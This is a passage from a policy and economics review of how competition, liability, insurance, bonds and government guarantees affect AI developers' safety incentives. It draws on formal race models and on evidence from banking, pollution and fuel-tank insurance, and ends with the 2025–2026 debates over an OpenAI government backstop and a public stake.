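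The critical market size also determines whether limiting resources helps. More resources per company always bring AGI closer. In a market above the critical size, they also make doom more likely, so a limit on computing power reduces the danger. In a market with few companies, extra resources can lower the risk by leaving some for safety work, so a limit can do harm. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. A government following this advice would need to know whether the market was above the critical size, which depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much companies expect to earn from it.

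Other models differ on the effect of extra competitors. In Polborn (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone once it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are at least two players, but they become less reckless as more join. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, particularly if their systems are technically alike. They may also release too late, because each would rather learn from the others' experiments. The case for expecting a harmful race is therefore strongest when being first is very valuable and companies would learn little by waiting.

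### The speed of a three-company race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster three frontier developers would go without a common rule than with one. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to put into making models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent of compute, and whatever remains goes to serving customers.

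A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the future profits of all of them. Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before models reach each level of capability, but it also keeps the world exposed to dangerous systems for longer. In the baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so going slower is safer.

Gan measures risk by cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk over the whole period and gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). The decision to delay by another month then works as follows:

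1. By arriving a month earlier, a racing company raises its expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. Of this, 0.25 percent comes from receiving profits sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the commercial prize.
2. Each company contributes a third of the total hazard. If it alone slows down, the hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three did.
3. The company therefore accepts another month only if the same delay by all three would reduce H by at least 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.083. At the racing pace, that is roughly two percentage points of catastrophe probability.

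Three companies acting together would accept the month for a reduction of just 0.0025, because a delay that applies to everyone leaves nobody's odds worse. In general, a racing company requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The baseline values are 3, 0.0025, 0.075 and 0.5.

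| Situation | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

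Removing the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each company first has to account for all the hazard its own research adds, removing the prize closes only 39 percent of the gap. The prize and the hazard that companies ignore multiply each other's effects, so neither percentage is the prize's true contribution, and the average of the two is 65 percent.

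These figures rest on judgments about a scenario. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies put exactly half their compute into capability research. For companies to want to race that fast, the market would have to reward a head start so strongly that a company a year ahead of a rival had 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning. Because Gan assumes this speed, the model can't be used to predict whether companies would choose it.

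If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and the average contribution of the contest falls to 44 percent. If that probability is below about 11.8 percent, delay does so little good that companies would go faster than the assumed pace even without a prize, so no strength of contest makes them choose that pace. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, though their questions are not specifically about a takeoff at full speed.

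The common rule also nearly halts capability research, leaving it less than a thousandth of compute for nearly six years, while total compute doubles every six months. The rule's benefit depends on safety knowledge growing steadily with time, and the model assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute. If the passage of time alone added no safety knowledge, even companies acting together would not slow down.

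The common rule also may not be best for society. It maximizes the companies' joint profits without accounting for what customers gain from better AI or what everyone else loses in a catastrophe. Companies could therefore still take too much risk with other people's lives even if they stopped racing.

### Compulsory safety research and the White House Accord

A government might respond by making every company devote more compute to safety. If each must put 25 percent of its compute into safety research, the probability of catastrophe in a race falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the companies follow a common rule on speed and put the same share into safety, the probability is 4.1 percent. The safety requirement achieves less on its own because the companies respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute.

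That response leaves no compute for customers. A company in the model can accept this because its payoff doesn't include revenue from services along the way. A real developer needs that revenue to pay its bills, so the model may exaggerate how much companies would speed up.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. It could still make companies do more safety work, which is the change that produces the fall to 53.6 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would race faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the improvement. The model does not cover whether the audits would work, and it does not include audits that delay a release. Auditors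 who could delay releases would affect speed as well.

In this model, open publication slows the race more than the Accord does. If every company published each capability finding at once, none could get ahead, because each company's research would advance all of them. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, they publish late and keep some findings private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

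### Whether one company's restraint slows its rivals

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are hopeful about a company that can credibly commit to going slower. In their model, its competitors respond by slowing down too, and everyone can end up better off. Gan finds that the response could go either way. Near an even race, rivals slow down only if

prize / value of a company without the prize > N(N − 2)

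When one company slows down, the others become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. With two companies, this is the only effect, so the rival always slows down. With three or more, better odds also make each further month of head start more valuable, which is a reason to speed up. The others then slow down when the prize makes up most of what they stand to lose. With four companies, the prize must be worth more than eight times as much as the rest of the company.

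Gan's baseline has three companies and a prize worth three times the rest of the company, which is exactly on the boundary where a small cut in one company's capability research has no effect on its rivals. A large cut does affect them. If one company reduces its capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring.

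Restraint can spread in both papers, but not very far in Gan's example. The company that holds back also gives up most of its chance at the prize, and it could do better by speeding up again. To be credible, a pledge to hold back would need outside enforcement, such as a contract with penalties or a law.

Restraint may be easier to sustain if companies can watch and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that can change their speed at any time. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced company's capability passes the threshold of what current safety knowledge can handle, and it rises less steeply the further capability goes past that threshold. Two evenly matched companies both pause if they are only a little past the threshold, but both race if they are far past it, probably because stopping there would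 leave most of the danger in place. Gan's model rules out this kind of pause because it fixes each company's research share for the whole period.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether companies have time to respond to each other.

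### Competing for customers

Customers enter the picture in Tsoy's model, where a provider supplies a language model to several downstream firms. The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, measured by the amount of safety-training data it collects.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
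4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

The provider invests in safety even though the firms pay for accidents, because it can recover part of the benefit when it negotiates its fee. With a flat fee and equal bargaining power, it receives 50 cents of every dollar its safety work saves the firms. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results.

The provider may invest too little because of the other 50 cents. Suppose its training data transfer imperfectly, so that 100 of its examples do as much good as 10 of a firm's own. The provider then collects about a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit, if bargaining power is equal and the firms still add training of their own. The firms would gain if they jointly paid the provider to collect more, but they negotiate separately, and each would benefit from an improvement that the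 others had paid for.

This doesn't necessarily make the final product less safe, because the firms make up the difference. A firm chooses its total safety level k to minimize the cost of accidents plus the cost of training:

Ab / k^β + λk

Here b reflects how much accidents cost, A is the sensitivity of the firm's profit to its costs, λ is the price of a unit of safety data, and β describes how quickly more data reduce accidents. The cost is lowest at the firm's target level:

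k = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

If β is 1, this is a square root, so doubling the cost of accidents raises the target by 41 percent. The firm pays for whatever part of the target the provider has not already covered. If the provider supplies 60 units towards a target of 100, the firm adds 40. When the cost of accidents doubles, the target rises to 141 and the firm's contribution to 81, about twice as much. A fine can therefore greatly increase a downstream firm's safety spending even when it raises total safety only moderately.

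In Tsoy's model, competition between the firms raises the target further, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the target is 53 percent higher than the level that would maximize the industry's profit. But competition also shrinks each firm's profits, and adding more firms can reduce what each is willing to spend. In Gan's model, companies take business from rivals by arriving earlier, so the same motive makes them less safe.

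The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare doesn't count the harm that accidents do to consumers. It also includes no loss in usefulness from safety training.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety. A standard for downstream firms has an effect only if it exceeds their existing target, in which case they do more on safety and the provider does at least as much as before. A standard for the provider works similarly. However, a very strict standard can make the technology unprofitable, so that the firms stop using the AI model or the provider leaves the market. These results assume perfect enforcement.

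Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari come to a different conclusion in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In their model, a developer creates a general-purpose system, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use. The two agree in advance how to divide the revenue. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

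Since the specialist obeys the law, this can happen only if the required minimum is lower than the level the two would have reached without it. The minimum must also be high enough for the creator to profit by leaving the work to the specialist. The exact range is easy to find in a simplified version, in which revenue is proportional to safety and each party's costs rise with the square of what it adds. If the creator would normally add c units of safety and the specialist d, the rule backfires when

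d + c/2 < required minimum < c + d

provided that the specialist still makes a profit.

Suppose the creator would normally add 4 units of safety and the specialist 6, for a total of 10. The law then requires the specialist to deliver a total of at least 9. If the creator adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 9 units. The creator loses its share of the revenue from one unit of safety but saves the cost of adding four, which in this example is twice as much. It therefore adds nothing, and safety falls from 10 to 9. A minimum of 7 would have no effect, because the creator would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A minimum of 11 would raise safety to 11.

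Tsoy attributes the difference between the two results to the other paper's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. In the example, the specialist normally adds 6 units to whatever it receives, so a creator that does less gets a less safe product and lower revenue. The legal minimum protects the creator from part of that loss. In Tsoy's model, each unit of safety data costs the same, so the firm restores its target level however little the provider has done. A minimum below that target gives the provider no new protection. The provider also negotiates its fee after investing, so the firm pays it less if it has left the firm more work.

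Which model fits better depends on the kind of fault. A travel agency can probably buy more training examples at a steady price to stop its chatbot giving legal advice. A hospital removing an obscure fault from someone else's AI model may find each improvement harder than the last, which is closer to the assumption behind the backfiring result. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari find that suitable standards for both companies can prevent the backfiring and even benefit both, because each can then rely on the other to do its part.

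### What regulators stand to gain

These models assume that the regulator does its job. Evolutionary models instead treat regulators as players with their own incentives, who gradually copy whichever behaviour brings the highest payoff. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, models users, developers and regulators together. In this model, checking developers properly is expensive, so regulators don't do it unless they gain something from it. Without those checks, developers have no reason to build trustworthy systems. Governments can help by rewarding regulators that do well, as long as the AI isn't too risky for its users. Alternatively, users can refuse to trust AI overseen by an ineffective regulator, which works if regulation isn't too expensive.

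*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, studies how to reward private companies that governments license to regulate AI developers. If paying these regulators a bounty for each violation they catch makes developers comply, the regulators earn nothing and stop investing in better ways to detect problems. The paper recommends paying regulators except when the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. The government then needs some way to find out what the regulators missed before an accident reveals it.

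## Evidence from other industries on guarantees, liability and insurance

Governments and courts have sometimes suddenly changed the share of their own losses that banks, chemical companies, oil producers and filling stations have to bear. Economists have used these changes to test whether companies become less careful when someone else will pay.

Comparing rescued companies with others would not answer the question, because companies are rescued only when they are already in trouble. Many of the studies therefore use a natural experiment, in which a change such as a new rule affects some companies and not others. The researchers measure how much each group changed over the same period and attribute the difference to the rule. This is reasonable if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

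### German banks that lost their guarantee

Public guarantees used to cover the debts of Germany's savings banks, which belong to local governments. Private banks complained to the European Commission that the guarantees were illegal state aid, and a settlement in July 2001 ended them. The savings banks were not in crisis at the time, so the change was not a response to their risk-taking.

In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012) studied 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks between 1996 and 2006. They measured each customer's financial health with a Z-score, which combines figures from its accounts, such as profits and debts. After the settlement, the average customer's score was 7.7 percent higher, the average loan was 17.5 percent smaller, and the interest margin was 0.88 percentage points wider. The banks had dropped some of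 their riskiest customers and become much choosier about new ones. The margin estimate is less dependable than the other two, because the 2010 version of the paper put the increase at only 0.46 percentage points, while the other estimates hardly changed between versions.

These results compare the savings banks before and after the settlement, so they could reflect a general trend towards caution. To check this, Gropp and colleagues looked at 877 other German banks that the change did not affect. They had no information on those banks' customers, so they compared how far the banks themselves were from insolvency and how much their profits fluctuated.

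| | Savings banks, 1995–2000 | Savings banks, 2001–2006 | Other banks, 1995–2000 | Other banks, 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from insolvency (higher is safer) | 3.18 | 3.68 | 4.26 | 3.62 |
| Fluctuation in return on assets | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.29% |

The savings banks became safer while the other banks became riskier, and the other banks' decline accounts for more than half of the relative improvement in the first row (0.64 out of 1.14). Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which may have hurt the other banks more. Some of the risky borrowers that the savings banks turned away may also have gone to the other banks, in which case the comparison counts them twice. Gropp and colleagues still got similar results when they compared each savings bank with the four other banks most like it.

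They think that lenders forced the savings banks to be more careful. In the weeks around the settlement, the average interest margin on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while the margin on other banks' bonds barely changed. The increase was small, and bonds were a minor source of money for these banks. Customer deposits, which were still insured, provided about 60 percent of their funding.

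Körner and Schnabel studied the same event in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* (2013) and reached the opposite conclusion, that the savings banks took more risk after the guarantees ended. They agree that borrowing became more expensive for these banks, but trace the increase to the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that the savings banks partly own. The extra cost reduced the savings banks' expected future profits, so they had less to lose from failing.

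The Landesbanken lost their guarantees under the same settlement. In *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (2014), Fischer, Hainz and colleagues examine 1,578 loans to German companies, most of which several banks made jointly. Before the settlement, the Landesbanken lent to companies about as risky as other banks' borrowers, at similar rates. Afterwards they lent to riskier companies, and their interest margins fell by 0.27 to 0.66 percentage points relative to those of other banks. The Landesbanken that faced the largest drop in credit ratings changed their behaviour the most.

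Fischer and colleagues blame the way the guarantees ended, which let the Landesbanken go on issuing guaranteed bonds until July 2005. The banks already knew that their future profits would be lower, which encouraged them to gamble, and their lenders still had no reason to monitor them. The banks borrowed heavily while the guarantee lasted. They took some of their risk outside ordinary lending, through investment vehicles that bought mortgage-backed securities with short-term debt. By 2006, Landesbanken sponsored 8.4 percent of the world market in this kind of debt, and that market collapsed a year later.

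The savings banks had the same four-year transition, so the transition can't fully explain why Gropp and colleagues found more caution among them. Part of the explanation may be that the Landesbanken relied on bond markets and could borrow large sums quickly, while most savings banks could not.

Guarantees may instead mainly affect the competitors of the banks that have them. Hakenes and Schnabel (2006), in *The impact of state guarantees on banks’ risk-taking*, report that protected banks did not take more risk but their unprotected rivals did. A guaranteed bank can borrow more cheaply and undercut its rivals, and a rival with thin profits has less to lose by taking risks.

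The German studies therefore give better support to the claim that when a government announces years in advance that a guarantee will end, the company has a reason to take risks while the guarantee still holds. They don't establish the broader claim that ending a guarantee makes a company more careful.

### How banks respond to the chance of a rescue

*Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011) examines how the expected chance of a rescue affects bank risk. The data cover 3,517 German banks between 1995 and 2006. In an average year, about 8 percent of the banks were in distress, meaning they would not have survived without help. Most of these received capital from an insurance fund run by their own banking association, and the rest merged with healthier banks.

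A bank that receives a rescue may have been reckless or merely unlucky. Dam and Koetter separate these explanations as follows:

1. They look at the distressed banks and estimate what made a rescue more likely. Rescues were less common around state elections, for example, and more common in states where they had been frequent before.
2. They use these patterns to estimate how likely each bank was to receive a rescue if it got into trouble. This includes banks that never did.
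3. They test whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often, after allowing for differences such as size, bad loans and the local economy.

An early version of Dam and Koetter's *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that banks were more likely to become distressed when they had a higher chance of being rescued. Each additional percentage point in the chance of rescue raised the probability of distress by 0.072 percentage points. An increase in the chance of rescue from 38 percent (one standard deviation below the average) to 89 percent (one standard deviation above it) raised the probability of distress from 6.2 to 9.9 percent. The published version gives a slightly smaller increase, from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

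The method works only if election dates and a state's history of rescues affect bank distress solely by changing the chance of rescue. This is plausible for election dates, which have little to do with how a bank lends. It's less convincing for the history of rescues, since a state that has rescued many banks may have an economy that makes banks fail. Dam and Koetter control for unemployment, growth and company bankruptcies, but these may not capture every economic cause of distress.

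The banks respond much less than the developer in the earlier example of a $10 billion failure. If that developer could pay for the whole harm and its chance of rescue rose from 38 to 89 percent, its probability of failure would rise almost sixfold, from 1.6 to 9.4 percent. The banks' probability of distress rose by a factor of 1.6. This may be because managers can lose their jobs even if their bank is rescued, and supervisors and auditors watch them even when it is healthy. The association's members also have a reason to monitor one another, because the fund's money comes from them.

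Supervisors could weaken the effect of an expected rescue, but only with fairly strong measures. Restricting or replacing a bank's managers lowered the probability of distress by about 0.62 percentage points. Fines lowered it by about 0.45, although this estimate was uncertain for many banks. Warnings, which supervisors used much more often, had no such effect. Fines generally still worked when Dam and Koetter measured risk in other ways, but restricting or replacing managers did not.

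How much of their own money owners have at stake also matters. In 2008, the US Congress raised the limit on insured bank deposits. Lambert, Noth and Schüwer find in *How do insured deposits affect bank risk?* that, as the theory predicts, affected banks with little capital took more risk and those with plenty did not.

A rescue can also change how investors treat other companies. Hett and Schmidt used the relation between the prices of US companies' debt and shares to measure how closely lenders were watching for risk. Lenders became less attentive after the government helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. Their attention almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed that September, probably because the government rescued several other financial companies soon afterwards. The effect was strongest for investment banks and large financial institutions, and there was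 no comparable effect for companies outside finance.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

The US Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average. If the polluter is an insolvent subsidiary, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Courts in some regions used to hold a parent responsible if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to do so. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited this responsibility to parents that had directly operated the polluting plant. The ruling reduced parents' potential liability in those regions but changed little where courts had already used a narrow test.

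*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in the two kinds of region, allowing for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, plants in the affected regions increased the toxic pollution they released into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. The estimate in a 2018 draft was 10 percent.

The plants polluted more because they did less to prevent it. Improvements to equipment and production processes that would have reduced pollution fell by 15 to 17 percent, while changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping, did not fall. The plants did not make more goods or employ more people.

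The increase in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in poor financial health, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. It was also concentrated among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel suggest that such companies cut spending on pollution control because they needed the money more urgently elsewhere. They acknowledge that other research has given conflicting results on whether troubled companies take more risk.

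The study measures pounds of pollution, not the harm it caused. The subsidiaries also remained liable up to the value of their own assets, so companies with no liability at all might respond more strongly. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that protection from liability reduces precautions, because the ruling affected otherwise similar plants differently and the researchers could observe some of the precautions as well as the pollution.

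A company that is liable for a very large sum may go bankrupt and pay little of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency claimed more than $2 billion each from Lyondell Chemical, Asarco and Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of its claims, according to Akey and Appel.

A company can also create a judgment-proof firm deliberately, by leaving its most dangerous work to a small business with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for evidence of this practice in US industries that exposed workers to carcinogens. The resulting cancers can take decades to appear, by which time a small company may no longer exist. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small companies by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. But technology, labour costs and other differences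 between industries also affect company size, and the study had no sudden change in the law that would isolate the effect of liability. The estimate is therefore much less reliable than Akey and Appel's.

Even a company that can afford to pay damages may decide that pollution is worth the risk. Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents from lawsuits to study DuPont's release of a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. The damage eventually cost DuPont about a billion dollars. They argue that polluting was still a rational decision for the company, given the chance that nobody would find out, even though prevention would have cost less than the harm to people's health. DuPont controlled most of the information about the danger, which made lawsuits, regulation and the risk to its reputation weaker deterrents. This is only one case, and the documents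 became available because the company got caught.

### Bonds for oil wells and insurance for fuel tanks

One remedy for judgment-proof companies is to make them arrange in advance for the money they may owe. An oil or gas producer has to plug its wells when they stop producing, because unplugged wells may leak into groundwater. A small producer can avoid the expense by going bankrupt. In the early 2000s, Texas began to require producers to post a bond. Typically, a surety company promises to pay for the clean-up, up to a fixed amount, if the producer doesn't. It charges a fee and can refuse a producer it considers too risky.

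Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, finds that a bond requirement substantially improved small producers' environmental performance and reduced their oil and gas production. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production, and most of the rest had cost society more than it was worth. A bond requirement can therefore improve safety partly by changing which companies stay in business. This requirement worked in a setting where inspectors can see whether a company has plugged a well and engineers can estimate the cost of plugging it beforehand.

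US law requires the owners of filling stations to show that they can pay for leaks from their underground fuel tanks. Many states helped by setting up public funds that insured owners against clean-up costs, typically for fees that did not depend on the condition of the tanks. An owner with old, rusting tanks then had little financial reason to replace them.

In the 1990s, Michigan closed its public fund for fuel tank leaks to new claims, so gas station owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with states that kept their public funds and found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. The main doubt is that leaks are counted only when someone notices and reports them, and an owner who fears higher premiums may be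 slower to do so.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explain why insurance can work better than the alternatives for underground fuel tanks. Small gas stations often have too little money to pay large fines. An agency also has too few inspectors to check that every station follows the safety rules, but it can much more easily check that every station is insured. The insurer then has a financial reason to inspect the tanks itself.

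### Suppliers that left the market

Liability can also discourage useful products. In the 1980s, a small US company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon supplied by DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, who sued. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont, which had earned a few cents from the material in each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent far more on lawyers than it had made from these sales. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials to manufacturers of permanent implants.

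*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) measured the consequences by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. Patenting of implants fell by about a third relative to the other devices. The suppliers' own patenting of new materials did not change significantly, probably because implants were a tiny part of their business. The suppliers' liability harmed the companies further down the supply chain, which could no longer get materials. Congress responded in 1998 with a law protecting suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits.

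A patent count can't show whether patients were better or worse off. Some of the lost inventions might have been dangerous, and manufacturers may have patented less because they expected lawsuits of their own. But the case shows how liability can shift from a company that can't pay damages to a richer supplier with little control over the product's design.

### Liability in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers set the rules. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of liability rules*, had participants play a company that could pay to make an accident less likely. An accident hurt other people, and the company did not always have enough money to compensate them. Participants invested more in safety when they were liable, and strict liability and negligence worked equally well.

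However, participants who faced no liability invested much more than the theory predicted, so introducing liability made less difference than expected. Presumably some of them didn't want to hurt strangers. Participants also had no competitors, and no investors or managers to overrule them, and the sums were small enough that being generous cost them little.

### How much of this applies to AI developers

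In several of these studies, companies took noticeably fewer precautions when they bore less of the harm, but they still took some. Toxic emissions rose by less than a tenth, and public funds that ignored the condition of tanks led to perhaps a quarter more leaks than private insurance. One reason may be that other controls remained in place. Banks have supervisors, and chemical plants need permits and must report their emissions. An AI developer with fewer such controls might respond more strongly to a change in its liability, though no study here measures this directly.

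The closest parallels are with ordinary AI failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice or a model that leaks customers' data. Such failures happen often enough for insurers to learn which precautions work and set premiums accordingly, as they did with fuel tanks. Each loss is also usually small enough for the company responsible to pay.

The effect of insurance on catastrophic failures would be much harder to measure. Suppose that each frontier developer had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that compulsory insurance would lower this to 0.8 percent, about the same proportional effect as in Michigan. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement by counting catastrophes, researchers would need about 35,000 developer-years with insurance and another 35,000 without it. Ten developers would take 7,000 years to provide that much data. By contrast,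 Dam and Koetter could study thousands of banks for 12 years, and 8 percent of them got into serious trouble in an average year. Insurers would have the same difficulty, because they could not use past claims to set a premium for a catastrophe that had never happened.

A bond has a similar limitation, because nobody knows what the worst AI accident would cost, and a bond large enough to cover it might be impossible to buy. Texas could base its amount roughly on the cost of plugging a well. A smaller bond could still give an AI start-up with few assets a reason to be careful. The Texas results suggest it would also push some small companies out of the market and leave more business to large ones. Whether that made AI safer would depend on whether large developers were more careful than small ones, as large oil producers were.

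If a downstream firm went bankrupt after an accident, the victims would probably try to sue the provider of the AI model. The provider might then refuse to serve hospitals or other high-risk customers, much as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. An AI provider would be less likely than DuPont to abandon its customers completely, because selling access to models is a large part of its business. It also has much more influence over how its product behaves, since it can change a model that gives dangerous answers, while DuPont could do little about a badly designed jaw implant. Liability is therefore easier to justify for AI providers than for suppliers of raw materials.

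Frontier developers are also larger and fewer than most of the companies in these studies. A government can let a filling station or a local savings bank fail, so the owners have reason to believe it will. The Landesbanken are a better comparison for a developer on which many other organisations depend. Fischer and colleagues point out that when the banks' formal guarantee ended, a weaker implicit one took its place, because the banks were still large and state-owned.

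Researchers can study developers' incentives before a catastrophe happens. Akey and Appel looked at pollution controls as well as pollution, and a similar study of AI could look at how long developers test their models, how many safety staff they employ, or how much compute they give to safety research. These are only substitutes for measuring harm, and developers might cut the precautions that outsiders can't see while keeping the visible ones. The chemical plants kept improving practices like record keeping but cut back on equipment upgrades.

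A comparison group would be harder to find for AI developers. Akey and Appel could compare plants because each plant is in one region and courts in different regions had different rules. A frontier developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many places, so a strict law in one state could change the model that customers receive everywhere. Downstream firms may therefore offer the best natural experiments. If hospitals in two states used the same AI model under different liability rules, researchers could compare how carefully the hospitals tested it before using it in patient care.

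## Whether AI developers face a hard budget

German savings banks had a written guarantee, so researchers could compare the years before and after it ended. A promise to rescue a frontier AI developer would probably be unwritten, so outsiders would have to infer it from what officials say, who would lose money if the developer failed, and what lenders charge. On that evidence, developers have generous private backers, but investors do not appear to be counting on a government rescue.

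### The backstop episode

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped to finance its chips with help from banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government. She said a government backstop would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more for every dollar of equity. Later that day, she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that using the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

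David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the country had at least five frontier developers, so if one failed, others would replace it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He thought that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail and leave the work to its competitors.

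In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October, OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman said that OpenAI had discussed guarantees only for American chip factories.

The requests in the letter would have made OpenAI's equipment cheaper without necessarily softening its budget. A tax credit of a fixed percentage doesn't grow when the company loses money, so OpenAI would still fail if it couldn't cover the rest of its costs. The backstop that Friar described would have softened its budget, because the government would have paid when OpenAI couldn't.

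In a remark more relevant to safety, Altman had told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He later explained that he meant disasters, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, not losses on data centres, and that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies. Public compensation for such disasters weakens a developer's incentive to prevent them only if it replaces the developer's own payment, and Altman did not say who would pay first.

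### A public stake in OpenAI

In June 2026, President Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI. The company might donate shares to a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" that would give citizens part of the gains from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested the idea to the administration in 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI was proposing a 5 percent stake, though the talks were still at an early stage, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

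Donating a stake to the government would bring OpenAI no cash and no promise of help. Engadget's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* notes that the government's 10 percent stake in the chip maker Intel, by contrast, came with an investment of nearly $9 billion.

Still, the government would lose money if OpenAI failed. At the company's early 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth about $43 billion, and a safety rule that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the fund about $4 billion. These sums are small beside a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion a year, so the shares alone would give the government little reason to rescue OpenAI or relax a rule. It would have a stronger motive if it depended on OpenAI's products. Asianet Newsable reports that the White House had just ordered national security agencies to adopt commercial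 AI models faster. Such dependence could soften OpenAI's budget even if the government owned no shares.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Private companies have already supported AI developers on a large scale. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI has similar arrangements with its suppliers. It has promised them about $1.15 trillion over a decade, according to Bahure's *The economics of the AI boom*, and some of them have bought OpenAI shares, including Amazon ($50 billion) and Nvidia ($30 billion).

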